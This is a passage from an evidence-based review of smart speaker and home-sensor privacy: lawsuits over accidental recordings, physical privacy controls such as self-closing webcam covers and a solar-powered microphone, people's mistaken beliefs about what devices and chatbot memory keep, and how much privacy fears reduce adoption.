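| Main allegation | Kept children's recordings indefinitely and didn't always delete data on request | Obtained private conversations through unintended Siri activations and shared some with others | Collected, used and disclosed recordings from false activations |
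| Payment | $25 million penalty | $95 million settlement | $68 million settlement |
| Court approval | 2023 | September 2025 | October 2026 |
| Company's position | Denied breaking the law | Denied all allegations | Denied all allegations |

Critics' strongest evidence is the case against Amazon. The FTC (2023) accused the company of keeping children's recordings "forever" and undermining parents' attempts to delete them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the government alleged that Amazon had sometimes failed to delete everything users asked it to, without telling them. The complaint covered adults' recordings and location data as well as children's. Besides the penalty, the court ordered Amazon to honour deletion requests and to delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent wanted to keep them.

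Amazon disagreed with the government's claims but confirmed that it kept children's recordings "until parents choose to delete them". It said it did this so that parents could see how their children used Alexa and so that it could improve its services. The dispute over storage was therefore about whether it was legal. Amazon's only response to the failed deletions, which matter more for integrity, was that it continuously audits and improves its deletion controls.

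In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved settlement payments to US owners of Siri devices "whose confidential or private communications were obtained by Apple" or shared with third parties after an unintended activation. The settlement covers September 2014 to the end of 2024. The quoted words define who could claim, and the judge decided that the settlement was fair without ruling on whether Apple had done what the owners alleged. Axios' *How to claim part of Apple's $95 million Siri lawsuit settlement* (2025) reports that Apple denied doing "anything improper or unlawful". Claimants could receive up to $20 per device for up to five devices, and Consumer Reports explains that they had to attest to an unintended activation.

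Google's case was similar. The official settlement site, *Google Assistant Privacy Class Action*, summarises the claim that Google broke its privacy promises by using accidental recordings to improve its speech recognition. Google denied the allegations, and the court did not decide who was right. The settlement also covers people who lived with a Google Assistant user, so some bystanders could claim. But earlier in the case, according to PPC Land, the judge had refused to let the privacy claims go forward on behalf of everyone affected, and had allowed this only for people who bought Google's devices.

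The size of a settlement is a poor measure of harm. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that $22.7 million went to the lawyers and that 1.49 million people had filed claims. That leaves an average of about $30 per claimant, before other costs. A company may pay this much because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more and force it to reveal how its products work.

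The owners in both cases also alleged that accidental recordings had led to targeted advertisements. Some Apple owners had seen advertisements for products soon after talking about them, but this evidence has the same weakness as the tent advertisement after lunch. No court tested the allegation, and the settlements add little to the case that devices listen for advertisers. However, the lawsuits do draw attention to a better-supported complaint, that companies used private speech nobody had meant to give them.

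### Whether accidental recordings are short and rare

Defenders of the devices reply that accidental recordings are short and rare, and that companies have improved their products since 2019.

Most false activations are too short to capture much of a conversation. The longer ones are harder to dismiss, because an owner can't choose which ten seconds the speaker will record. A few mistakes in a row can also do much more damage than one, as when an Echo sent a conversation to a contact.

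Whether accidental triggers are rare depends on the smart speaker and the household. The results from the soundproof chamber suggest that a home with four hours of television a day would have more than one accidental trigger a day for "Alexa", but only about one every nine days for "Hey Siri". Owners' reports fit this range. In a late-2018 survey by Voicebot (2020), nearly half of smart speaker owners said they woke their assistant by accident at least once a week, and 28.5% said it happened daily. Such surveys probably miss some accidental triggers, because owners can report only the ones they notice.

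Accidental recordings can be rare in any one home and still be common across all of a company's devices. Amazon had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa by 2019. If each made one accidental recording a week, Amazon would receive about 14 million a day. Any one recording would be very unlikely to reach a human reviewer, but reviewers would still hear many private conversations, as the contractors described.

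The claim that products have improved is partly right. Google introduced its sensitivity setting in April 2020, Apple has moved its wake-word checks onto recent devices, and Amazon lets customers delete recordings automatically. Dubois and colleagues also saw signs that Echo Dots were learning to avoid false activations, because some sounds that had reliably activated them in November 2019 rarely did so three months later. The researchers noted that this learning could itself involve building profiles of people's voices.

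Other changes have gone the opposite way, especially at Amazon. Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode by default, which makes mistakes more likely. In 2025 Amazon also removed an option that let some Echo owners avoid sending it their voice recordings. Better wake-word detection wouldn't answer the objection to that change, which was deliberate. Owners can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but their speech is still sent to its servers.

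## The view that people trust only what they can check

Some designers think people continue to distrust sensing devices, even when companies reassure them and behave well, because they can't check what the devices are doing. When an owner presses the microphone button on an Amazon Echo, a light changes colour. Amazon says the button also cuts power to the microphones, but the owner can't see that happen, and a device that left its microphones on could show the same light. Customers therefore can't tell a company that keeps its promises from one that doesn't. On this view, they need a sensor whose state they can check for themselves.

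### Mute buttons that people don't believe

In *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub found that smart speaker owners rarely used the privacy controls, which didn't fit their needs well. Some people also doubt that the controls work. For *Powering for Privacy* (2023), Do, Arora and colleagues interviewed ten people who avoided smart speakers mainly because of privacy. One asked, "how do I know it's actually muted?" Another said a physical gap in the circuit would be more convincing.

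Earlier studies found that some owners unplugged their smart speakers when they wanted to be sure the devices weren't listening. This works, but they then have to plug the speaker back in and wait for it to restart before using it. Other people cover the speaker with a towel or move away from it, without knowing how much it can still pick up.

Laptop owners have reason to doubt the light beside their webcam. In 2014, researchers showed that software could turn on the camera in some MacBooks without turning on the light, according to *Smart Webcam Cover* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2021). The paper also cites an estimate that as many as 59% of US laptop users cover the camera by hand.

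Chandrasekaran, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *PowerCut and Obfuscator*, gave 24 households two devices meant to be easier than unplugging a smart speaker. One cut the speaker's power by remote control, and the other jammed its microphones with ultrasound. Besides privacy, the households wanted something that was easy to use and looked all right in the room. The jammer also has the problem that people cannot hear whether it is working.

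People can dislike a smart speaker's mute button without distrusting it. Chalhoub and Flechais, in *Alexa, are you spying on me?*, interviewed 13 smart speaker users, all of whom trusted the manufacturer to keep their data secure. They complained that muting meant walking over to the speaker and pressing a button. One kept her Echos on high shelves and wanted to mute them by voice, though she would still have needed another way to unmute them, since a speaker that can hear "unmute" is still listening. Another participant unplugged his speakers only when a particular client visited, who had once looked uneasy on noticing the lights that meant the speaker was listening.

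These people had chosen to live with a smart speaker, while the ten who doubted the mute button had chosen not to. Doubts about mute buttons may therefore be much more common among people who avoid the devices than among those who use them.

### From tangible privacy to three principles

The idea of a control that people can see working came from research on bystanders. *Tangible Privacy* (Ahmad, Farzan and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that a visitor who asks the owner to turn a camera off may still be recorded, because many devices have no "real" off button. *Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants* (Ahmad, Akter and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea in an online experiment with 261 people. Participants considered voice assistants with built-in physical controls more trustworthy and more usable than those without. But they saw only virtual prototypes, so the result concerns first impressions.

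Do, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, apply the idea to people who distrust their own devices. They propose three principles:

- **Direct physical manipulation.** People should control the sensor through an action they already understand from everyday life, such as putting something opaque in front of a lens.
- **Perceptible assurance.** People should be able to see or feel whether the sensor can record, and the sign should be physically unable to mislead them. An indicator light could share the sensor's power supply, for example, so that neither works without the other.
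- **Activation that follows the user's intent.** The sensor should start only when someone deliberately starts it, and stop by itself when they have finished.

The microphone button on an Amazon Echo has three weaknesses. The owner presses a physical button but can't see what it does inside the case. Nothing shows the owner that the light depends on whether the microphones have power. The owner also has to remember to press the button.

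### A webcam cover that closes itself

The controls people already trust can fail when people forget to use them. Do, Park and colleagues surveyed 200 people who covered their webcams by hand, and 61.5% could recall a recent time when they had left the camera uncovered by mistake.

The Smart Webcam Cover is a thin film that stays opaque unless a current runs through it, so it still blocks the camera if the battery dies. When a video call ends, a small sensor detects that the laptop's webcam light has gone out, and the film turns opaque. To clear it for the next call, the owner has to press a button while the webcam light is on.

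The button was added because one interviewee found a flaw in an earlier version, which opened automatically when the webcam light came on. The interviewee realised that an intruder who controlled the light could also open the cover. In the later version, an intruder sees only the closed film, whether they turn the light on or film with it off. Software could presumably keep the film clear after a call by keeping the light on, but the owner could notice.

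People didn't automatically trust the film. The researchers had also built a cover with a motor that slid a solid flap across the lens. Interviewees found this cover more convincing because they could see it move and hear it whirr, but they thought it was too bulky to use. The final version kept the film and added a buzzer that sounds when it opens or closes.

### A microphone that runs on room light

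Candid Mic, the microphone that Do, Arora and colleagues built, has a clamshell case. The bottom half holds solar cells. The lid holds the microphone and the radio, which needs very little power because it alters radio waves from a separate transmitter instead of producing its own. The wires between the two halves run through the hinge.

When the owner opens the case, the ends of the wires touch and room light reaches the solar cells, so the microphone starts working. Closing the case separates the wires and blocks the light, and the microphone stops because the design has no battery. A small magenta display turns clear when it receives power, revealing green paper underneath. The display runs on its own two cells, so the green shows that the case is open and the room is lit but doesn't confirm that the microphone has power.

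Candid Mic doesn't close by itself, so the owner can still forget to close it. While it is shut, nobody can call out to it from across the kitchen, which removes the main convenience of an always-available sensor. Chalhoub and Flechais asked their 13 participants about a speaker that didn't always listen, and 12 rejected the idea. The woman with the Echos on high shelves is disabled, and said she valued being able to ask Alexa for things without having to find her phone or another person. Opening a case by hand would be a serious barrier for her.

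### What the trials found

Both trials showed each participant the new design and an ordinary one, in varying order.

| | Smart Webcam Cover | Candid Mic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 people who had forgotten to cover their webcams | 16 people worried about smart speakers recording them |
| Compared with | A manual cover | An Echo Dot's mute button |
| How they judged it | Watched videos of both | Handled both |
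| Belief they rated | It always covers the webcam when I want it closed | The muted microphone can't hear me |
| Median rating, new design and old | 5 and 3 | 5 and 2.5 |
| Rated the new design higher, equal, lower | 15, 2, 3 | 14, 1, 1 |

Both improvements are large for such small groups and unlikely to be due to chance, but they are narrow. The webcam cover did better only on timing. When participants rated whether it would block the lens completely, the median was 4 for both covers. People were more confident that Candid Mic was off than they were with the Echo, but slightly less confident that it would hear them once unmuted, with a median of 4.5 against 5.

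The comparison with the Echo was also somewhat unfair. Participants could see the break in Candid Mic's wiring, but Do, Arora and colleagues didn't tell them that the Echo has a hardware switch too. The researchers acknowledge that this may have lowered the Echo's ratings. Some of the difference in ratings could therefore come from what participants knew rather than what they could see.

Another problem with the Candid Mic result is that the researchers simulated the device, because the prototype worked only in a very precise position. A hidden microphone picked up what the participant said to Candid Mic, and a researcher behind a one-way mirror fed the words to the Alexa app whenever the case was open. A concealed battery ran the display. Several participants correctly suspected a trick. One thought the gap in the wires might be a deception, and another thought the display might run on a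 circuit unrelated to the microphone.

The researchers told everyone afterwards that the prototype was simulated, which is a normal way to test a design. Still, most participants became more confident because of a visible sign that had no connection to the microphone recording them. A dishonest manufacturer could presumably get the same effect. Do, Wu and colleagues call this danger "privacy theater" and give the example of a Candid Mic with a hidden capacitor, a part that stores electricity, which would keep the microphone running after the case closed.

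### When a cover lowers trust

The strongest evidence against the designers comes from home security cameras. Shalawadi, Getschmann and colleagues (2024), in *Manual, Hybrid, and Automatic Privacy Covers for Smart Home Cameras*, showed 90 camera users videos of an Amazon camera with no cover and with three different covers. The manual cover slid on and off by hand. The hybrid cover closed by itself after use but had to be lifted by hand, much like the webcam cover. The automatic cover opened and closed by itself.

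The bare camera got the highest average trust score (46.6), followed by the manual cover (43.6), the hybrid (41.2) and the automatic cover (39.8). Participants also found the bare camera the least creepy.

The two studies asked about different things, which may explain why this result appears to contradict the webcam trial. Do, Park and colleagues asked whether a cover would be closed when the owner wanted it closed. Shalawadi and colleagues used a general scale of trust in a device, and most of their participants had bought the camera to guard their homes. A security camera with its cover on may miss a burglar. Several participants worried that they would forget to uncover the camera, and others worried that someone could hack the automatic cover. One felt safer with the bare camera because it came from Amazon, "a trusted company".

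When participants ranked the four cameras, the bare one and the one with the automatic cover tied for the most first places, but on average the automatic cover ranked highest and the bare camera lowest. People who put the bare camera first were less worried about privacy than those who chose the automatic cover. Of the 90 participants, 23 had at some point felt the need to cover the lens, including one who put a book in front of it. A physical control seems to help people who are mainly afraid of the camera, but it can reduce trust among those mainly worried about what the camera might miss.

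### The flash on the stairs

People may also want to check that a sensor is on. *Disseminating Ambient Assisted Living in Rural Areas* (Leitner, Felfernig and colleagues, 2014) describes the Casa Vecchia project, which fitted the homes of older people in rural Austria with motion sensors, door contacts and other devices. The system alerted a relative, friend or neighbour if a home stayed inactive for unusually long.

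The first motion sensors flashed whenever they detected movement. One woman found this reassuring, especially when she used the stairs. She could see from the flash that the system had registered her arrival on the other floor, and she took this to mean that someone would respond if anything went wrong. Most of the other participants found the flashing annoying and no longer had it after the early phase.

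One woman's experience is weak evidence, but another device in the same project shows more clearly what happens when people can't see a device's state. Many homes had a wireless button by the front door that cut the power to the stove and other dangerous appliances. Unlike an ordinary switch, the button sprang back after each press, so it looked the same whether the power was on or off. People came home, forgot to press it again, and found that the stove had no power. In the early months they often called the electrician or the researchers. Some eventually stuck notes on the door or the stove as reminders.

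Casa Vecchia also provides a good argument against the claim that people trust only what they can check. Participants had no way to check the system's security, and some feared that burglars could hack it to find out whether anyone was home. But the participants knew who had installed the system, and Leitner and colleagues report that trust in the university and the project team overcame this fear, although it never went away.

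### After the recording has left the house

Do, Wu and colleagues limit their argument to data collection by devices that people own and operate themselves. They leave out storage, transfer and later use because these happen out of users' reach. Someone who opens Candid Mic to ask for a recipe has no more control over the recording than any other Alexa user. A physical control could prevent many accidental recordings, but it couldn't have made Amazon delete children's recordings or kept contractors from listening to recordings that companies had stored.

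One proposal is to let people buy a microphone from one company and connect it to another company's speaker. The microphone's maker would then have less reason to collect their speech. This might make people more likely to believe that the off switch works, but the speaker company would still receive every command.

Software can protect data at later stages. De Vaere and Perrig (2023), in *Hey Kimya, Is My Smart Speaker Spying on Me?*, propose a system that protects sensor data inside the device through isolation and "amnesia". It needs no new hardware and slows the device very little, but an owner looking at the speaker would see no difference.

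For data that does leave the device, a company can publish its servers' code for outsiders to inspect, but this doesn't prove that the servers run that code. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone, tries to provide that proof. Apple publishes the servers' software and enters a cryptographic fingerprint of each version in a public log that it can't secretly rewrite. When a server starts, its hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded. The phone checks this record against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed version can read it. To install software that kept people's requests, Apple would have to publish that version, where researchers could find it, or phones wouldn't use the server.

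This is a much stronger guarantee than a privacy policy, but it still depends partly on Apple, which designs the server hardware that signs the statement and writes the phone software that checks it. It also depends on outsiders to do the inspecting. The system covers only what happens to a request on the server, so it can't show whether the phone should have sent the request.

### Relying on experts

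Almost no owners could carry out these checks. Someone who doubts that the Echo's microphone button works may see a signed statement from a server as another hidden mechanism that the company says is there.

But people need experts to check physical controls too. Metal-lined wallets are supposed to stop strangers from reading contactless cards, but Do, Wu and colleagues cite research that found metal sleeves may not block the signal completely. A capacitor hidden in a Candid Mic would fool an owner who looked at the device, though not an engineer who took it apart. It also took specialists to discover that the MacBook's webcam light could fail to come on, and that the Echo's indicator light was trustworthy.

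Lay people can reasonably rely on such checks if the experts are independent of the manufacturer, can examine what customers actually use, and are free to publish unfavourable findings. People already rely on inspectors for lifts and medicines on much the same terms, but it is less certain that they will do so for servers. The Casa Vecchia participants trusted a university, which is encouraging, but they had met the researchers. Few iPhone owners will ever meet anyone who has inspected Apple's servers. None of these trials tested whether outside verification makes ordinary users trust a device more.

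## What people believe their devices record

People disagree about how much device owners get wrong, with some calling the fear of secret recording mistaken and others calling the distrust earned. Studies that compare beliefs with what devices do have found mistakes in both directions. Some people think a sensor records more than it does and would be reassured by the facts. Others don't realise how much data a company keeps and might be alarmed to find out.

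### Sensors mistaken for cameras

Between 2016 and 2018, Ntsweng, Kodyš and colleagues installed a monitoring system in the homes of 19 older people in Singapore, most of whom lived alone (*Lessons Learned From the Integration of Ambient Assisted Living Technologies*, 2025). The system had motion sensors, contact sensors on the front door and fridge, and a pressure mat under the mattress, but no camera or microphone. Residents still suspected the sensors of filming them, and one woman worried about "the sensors taking videos in the toilet".

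Some residents took their afternoon naps in a chair so that the mat wouldn't register them, because they feared that someone would think them lazy. (The paper mentions "some" residents in one place and one participant in another, so this may have been a single person.) They were right that the mat detected sleep, and staff at the local care centre could see on an app how long each resident had slept. The residents misunderstood only the system's purpose, which was to find worrying changes in their routines. Learning that there was no camera would not have eased this fear, so the researchers also had to explain that nobody was judging how much they slept.

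Residents' fear of being filmed faded with time. Ntsweng and colleagues think this was because residents came to understand that the sensors couldn't take video. But the woman who had worried about the toilet said that she "got used to it", and she could have done so while still believing that there was a camera.

The most suspicious people may also be missing from the 19. At the first briefing, a man his neighbours seemed to look up to refused the sensors because he feared radiation. Several others then dropped out, even though the researchers had explained that the system was safe.

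*I had eyes on me to help me* (Oh, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 older people in Philadelphia who had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that still allows people to live independently. Each had spent a year with a depth sensor in the living room. The sensor used infrared light to measure how they walked, to try to spot signs that they might fall, and showed them only as silhouettes.

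Many worried at first that someone would see them undressed. Some relaxed when they learned about the silhouettes. Others avoided walking around naked or wore thick coats indoors as a precaution.

The silhouettes could ease fears of embarrassing pictures, but not worries about stored data. The sensor sent its raw data to cloud storage, and software used it to track each person's walking for a year, so someone might still worry that an insurer could learn they had become unsteady. The large majority of those interviewed had no concerns about how the system collected data. However, they probably worried less than most people would, because they had all kept the sensor for the full year and several said they trusted the research team.

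Visitors were sometimes more suspicious than the people they were visiting. One woman's friends asked, "is it recording me?", and she told them that it "ain't paying you no attention". She was probably wrong, because a visitor who crossed the room would presumably have appeared in the raw data too.

### Owners who heard their own recordings

Smart speaker owners often make the opposite mistake. In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 Americans who owned an Amazon or Google speaker. To get people to think about real recordings instead of recordings in general, they wrote a browser extension that fetched each owner's recordings from the company's servers and presented five of them at random during the survey. The researchers couldn't hear the recordings.

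At the time, both companies kept recordings until the owner deleted them, but only 48.3% of owners knew this. Another 41.4% thought the companies kept recordings temporarily, 4.3% thought they kept none, and 6% weren't sure. More than half (56%) didn't know about the web page where they could review their recordings. Of those who knew about it, 45% didn't know they could also delete recordings there.

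Some owners were upset by what they heard. "I was kind of shocked to hear my son's voice in the recording," one parent wrote. But 55.2% of owners didn't want to delete any of the five recordings, often because they found their own requests too dull to worry about, and only 13.8% wanted to delete them all. Owners objected more to long storage. They were willing to let the company keep 90.8% of the recordings for a week, but called it unacceptable to keep 47.4% forever.

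Learning the truth therefore didn't turn most owners against their speakers, though almost a quarter said they would now do something to protect their privacy. The survey didn't measure trust before and after, so it can't show how much trust owners lost. It also probably missed the most suspicious owners, who would have been reluctant to install the extension. One participant called installing it a "bigger leap of trust" than owning the speaker.

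The recordings also gave owners direct evidence of accidental triggers. They said more than 10% of the recordings were unintentional, even though the extension had filtered out those the assistant had already identified as mistakes. At that rate, the median owner's 1,850 stored interactions would include about 185 unintentional ones.

Automatic deletion has since made some of the mistaken beliefs true for some owners. For example, the belief that recordings are temporary may now be correct, depending on the speaker's settings.

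### The companies people leave out

An owner may know that a recording exists without knowing who receives it. Abdi, Ramokapane and Such (*More than Smart Speakers*, 2019) asked 17 users of Amazon and Google speakers to explain what happened when they made different kinds of request. Of the 13 who used built-in features such as weather reports, 10 thought the speaker handled the request by itself. About half of all the participants thought the speaker itself stored their data.

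Users left out even more when other companies were involved. A request to play a song on Spotify goes to Amazon's or Google's servers and then to Spotify's, but 10 of the 11 people who used third-party apps like this didn't mention the app's provider when describing how the speaker handled a request. Of the six who controlled other devices by voice, five thought the speaker communicated directly with the light bulb or television. None of the six considered that the bulb's manufacturer might store their commands.

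All 17 users worried that someone might listen to them through the speaker, usually hackers, governments or advertisers. They rarely considered Amazon, Google or the app makers a threat, although these companies receive their requests. A user could therefore overestimate the risk from strangers while underestimating the risk from the manufacturer.

A mistaken mental model can also lead to precautions that don't work. One Google Home owner preferred to look up a relative's illness on a computer, so that the speaker wouldn't store the question. If they were signed in to Google on the computer, the company might have kept the search anyway.

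Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, found similar gaps among five New Yorkers aged 62 to 85. Each had spent at least five weeks with an Amazon Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers gave them cards naming possible recipients of their data, such as their doctor, an Amazon employee and the maker of an app they had used. Participants didn't know who could see their data. They also struggled to tell Alexa's own features from other companies' apps, which can speak in the same voice. They expressed little worry at first but raised more concerns as they talked through specific cases. This suggests that surveys that only ask people whether they worry about privacy may miss some of what they would object to.

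People can also forget that others in their household may be able to review their recordings. Anyone with the password to an Amazon account can review the recordings on it, including a grandchild who set up the speaker. In the survey by Malkin and colleagues, 71.6% of owners thought nobody else at home had access to their recordings. Up to 27.6% of all respondents may have been wrong about this, because they also said someone else at home had the speaker's app.

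### Beliefs compared with privacy policies

Al-Ameen, Chauhan and colleagues (2021), in *A Look into User's Privacy Perceptions and Data Practices of IoT Devices*, tested beliefs about a much wider range of products. They chose 28 devices, from an Amazon Echo Dot to a smart pet feeder, and showed four to each of 42 people in Logan, Utah. Participants said what they thought each device collected, what it shared with other companies and how long it kept data. The researchers compared these answers with each device's privacy policy.

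| What participants judged | Type of device | Thought yes, policy said no | Thought no, policy said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects audio or video | Smart home | 16% | 14% |
| Collects personal information, such as name or date of birth | Smart home | 25% | 15% |
| Collects data on how people use it | Smart home | 10% | 30% |
| Keeps data forever | Smart home | 58% | 0% |
| Keeps data forever | Toys and games | 0% | 83% |
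| Collects bank or card details | Pets | 0% | 96% |
| Shares location | Health and exercise | 67% | 0% |

People were about as likely to be too suspicious about audio and video in the home as not suspicious enough. On other questions, nearly all the errors went in one direction, which depended on the device. People overestimated how long smart-home devices kept data and underestimated how long toys kept it.

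Khatun and colleagues cite this research as showing that around 30% of users didn't know their smart-home devices collected personal information. The figure in the original table is 15%, and the 30% in the same column is for data on how people use the device.

Only six people judged each device, so 83% could mean that five of the six were wrong about a single toy. Most participants were also under 35, and most were students.

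A privacy policy is also an imperfect measure of the truth, because it describes what a company says it does. Amazon promised to delete data on request, but the US government later alleged that it didn't always do so. Some answers that looked too suspicious because they contradicted a company's policy may therefore have been right.

Khatun and colleagues had 35 owners install software that showed how often their devices sent data and where it went, but not what it contained. Afterwards, 28 of the 35 at least somewhat agreed that most of their expectations had been confirmed.

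Only 11 owners had agreed beforehand that their devices handled personal data in their best interests, so at least 17 of the 28 must have started out neutral or distrustful. Some of them may have meant that their devices were as bad as they had expected. The owners had also joined a waiting list for the software, so they probably knew more about their devices than most people do.

### Why people guess wrong

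Most devices give their owners little sign of what they record. A motion sensor and a camera can both be small plastic boxes on a wall. Once an Echo's light goes out, nothing on the speaker shows whether Amazon has kept the recording. Khatun and colleagues point out that people who post on social media may see that the post includes their location, while a thermostat sends data without anyone noticing.

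The word "record" adds to the confusion because people use it to mean listening, storing or sending. If an owner says their speaker doesn't record people, that may be true of most conversations in the room but false of every command. A survey that asks only whether a speaker records people doesn't show which meaning the owner had in mind.

Few people read privacy policies, and those who do may still not learn what they want to know. When Malkin and colleagues ran their survey in February 2019, the policies didn't clearly state that employees might listen to recordings, and the press had not yet reported it. Many owners would have wanted to know, since those surveyed found review by a person unacceptable for 31.3% of their recordings, compared with 15.3% for review by a computer.

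Without reliable information, people reason from what the manufacturer stands to gain. One of the Utah participants felt that "most companies share whatever they can, so that they can make money". This may explain why so many thought fitness devices shared their location, contrary to the policies. The belief that phones listen for advertisers follows similar reasoning.

But thinking about a company's interests can also make people more trusting. Some of the people Abdi and colleagues interviewed trusted Amazon or Google not to share data because of recent scandals, presumably thinking the companies would want to avoid another one. Others mentioned the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and suspected that their speaker's maker was sharing data too.

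People also guess what a device collects from what it is for. In about half of cases, the Utah participants thought that a device collected information because it needed that information to work. Almost nobody guessed that pet devices collected payment details, perhaps because a pet feeder has no obvious use for them. This reasoning probably makes people too trusting of products that seem simple or harmless, because a company can collect data for reasons unrelated to what the device does.

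### Assistants that remember

Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, can also make notes about a user during one conversation and use them in later ones. Recent studies have found similar mistakes in what people believe about these notes, but the studies mostly concern chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about smart speakers.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite errors. Some people think that an assistant learns from every chat and remembers their secrets, and others think that it remembers nothing. "Memory" can mean what the model learned in training, which doesn't change during ordinary use, or the text of the current conversation. It can also mean the logs and profiles that the company stores outside the model and feeds back into later chats, which carry many of the privacy risks. Someone who hears, correctly, that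 using the model doesn't change it might wrongly conclude that the company keeps nothing.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), drawing on earlier research, reports that most users assume sensitive details stay within a single chat. But *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an analysis of ChatGPT's memory, found that the system had much more control than users over what was saved. A user who tells an assistant to remember a nut allergy may not realise that it could also save the divorce they mentioned while asking for recipes for one.

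These mental models seem to be connected with trust. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people, who had four different ideas of how data moved between a chatbot and the services connected to it. Their trust in these services varied with the idea they held. Interviews with so few people can't show whether the idea produced the trust or whether people who already trusted the company imagined a safer system.

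People are also confused about deletion. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study in which many chatbot users had mistaken expectations about what deleting their data or opting out of its use for training would do. Alexa owners could easily make the same mistake about recordings that Amazon has already used for training.

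## How far fear of recording lowers adoption

Many people who worry about smart speakers own one anyway. They are the best evidence for the view that people adopt a device if it does something they want, and then either stop worrying about it or resign themselves. If that view is right, fear of recording changes what people say much more than what they buy. This seems true of mild worries, but it is less clear for strong ones, because surveys of a device's owners leave out the people who refused it.

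### The case that usefulness decides

In Ofcom's *Smart speakers research with the public* (2022), a study for the British communications regulator, 15 people without a smart speaker received one to try for a week. Most had never bought one because they saw no need for it. A few disliked the idea of being listened to, but for them this was a secondary reason. After the trial, 13 of the 15 said they would keep the speaker. Of the remaining two, one still saw little use for it and the other found it hard to use.

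The same research included 100 people who already used smart speakers. Asked to choose up to three concerns from a list, 67 chose someone listening to private conversations and 53 chose companies using their data. Only 12 had no concerns. Yet well over half rated their speaker 9 or 10 out of 10, and Ofcom describes most participants as "resigned to living with these niggles".

The trial favoured the usefulness view because the speakers were free, it lasted only a week, and the researchers had excluded anyone who firmly rejected smart speakers. The trial shows that a device's usefulness can outweigh a vague worry, but not what would persuade someone who has decided against having a microphone in the house.

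People also accept more monitoring when they need it more. Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues (2025), in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, asked 112 people aged 50 and over in the New York region about home sensors that take no pictures. The odds that participants felt comfortable with the sensors were 1.46 times as high when they imagined being home alone, and 2.21 times as high when they imagined being ill. If half of a group were comfortable with the sensors in ordinary circumstances, the increase for illness would bring that share to about 69%. Participants were also much more willing to have several sensors in the bedroom or bathroom if they were ill. In discussions, however, the same people raised strong concerns about privacy and losing their independence, so they seem to have found the sensors more worthwhile when imagining illness,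 but still intrusive.

### Nine who saw no use and eight who refused

For *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub interviewed 17 smart speaker users and 17 non-users around an American university in summer 2017. All the non-users had considered getting a speaker and decided against it. Nine thought it did too little to justify the cost, and the other eight refused because of privacy or security concerns.

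Eight out of 17 is a poor estimate of the share of non-owners who refuse a smart speaker over privacy. The researchers left out people who gave price as their main or only reason, which makes privacy look more important than it would in the whole population. They also left out anyone who had never considered a smart speaker, some of whom may have ruled it out because of the microphone.

The eight differed in how firmly they refused. A few were certain they would never have a smart speaker at home, while others might have reconsidered if companies had addressed their concerns. One participant who spoke passionately about privacy would not buy a speaker but might accept a free one. For someone like this, a large enough discount may outweigh the fear.

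The users expressed few worries, but partly for bad reasons. Many thought that recording everything would take too much storage and computing power, but a transcript needs little space. They also trusted Amazon or Google not to pass their data to other companies, although app makers already received some of it. Some added that nobody would find their conversations interesting. Lau and colleagues took it as a sign of unease that the users needed to argue both that companies couldn't record everything and that it wouldn't matter if they did.

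Six of the 17 users had not weighed privacy against convenience. Five avoided thinking about it, and the sixth had never connected smart speakers with privacy until the interview. Their decision to own a speaker is therefore weak evidence that they would have found the risk acceptable if they had understood it.

### Pragmatism and cynicism

People who worry about a smart speaker but keep using it may be privacy pragmatists or privacy cynics. Pragmatists have weighed the risk against the benefit and decided that the speaker is worth it, so a new scandal might lead them to unplug it. Cynics keep it because they think resisting is pointless when companies will get the data anyway, not because they find the risk acceptable. They would see a new scandal as confirmation of what they already believed.

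*Privacy and smart speakers* (2021) reports a survey of 367 British current and former smart speaker users in autumn 2019, shortly after the press revealed that contractors listened to recordings. On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very high concern), Echo users averaged 3.14 for contractors but only 1.69 for other members of their household. Users rarely took precautions against either. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), they averaged 1.76 for measures such as muting or unplugging the speaker, 1.64 for those such as deleting recordings, and 1.44 for those such as avoiding sensitive topics nearby. Almost three quarters never turned the speaker off for a private conversation.

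The researchers conclude that users show "privacy pragmatism or privacy cynicism", but their data aren't enough to tell which. People who worried more about Amazon or Google were more likely to protect themselves, as pragmatists would. But people who worried more about the government were less likely to review or delete their recordings, which looks more like cynicism. Both results are uncertain because people who worry about one institution tend to worry about others, which makes the separate effects hard to estimate. A combined score for worries about companies, contractors, app makers and government predicted none of the protective measures.

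Interviews are better at separating acceptance from resignation, because people can explain why they did nothing. Of the 17 users in the American study, 11 knowingly gave up some privacy for convenience. Nine of these were comfortable with the exchange, though some regretted having to make it. The other two had once tried hard to protect their privacy but had given up. "It was just too much to fight," one of them said. Sales figures would not distinguish these two from satisfied customers.

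### Which sensors older people resist

Fear of recording should matter most for sensors that can pick up words or pictures. Igarashi and Nihei (2023) tested this in *Survey on the Acceptance of Ambient Sensors*, an online survey of 400 Japanese people aged 65 and over. Half lived alone and half only with their spouse, and the sample had equal numbers of men and women, and of people under and over 75. Participants rated how much they would resist having each of ten kinds of sensor at home, from 1 ("extremely not resist") to 7 ("extremely resist"), with 4 as neutral.

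| Sensor | Purpose given in the question | Average resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | To detect biometric information | 4.83 |
| Camera | To detect human movement | 4.79 |
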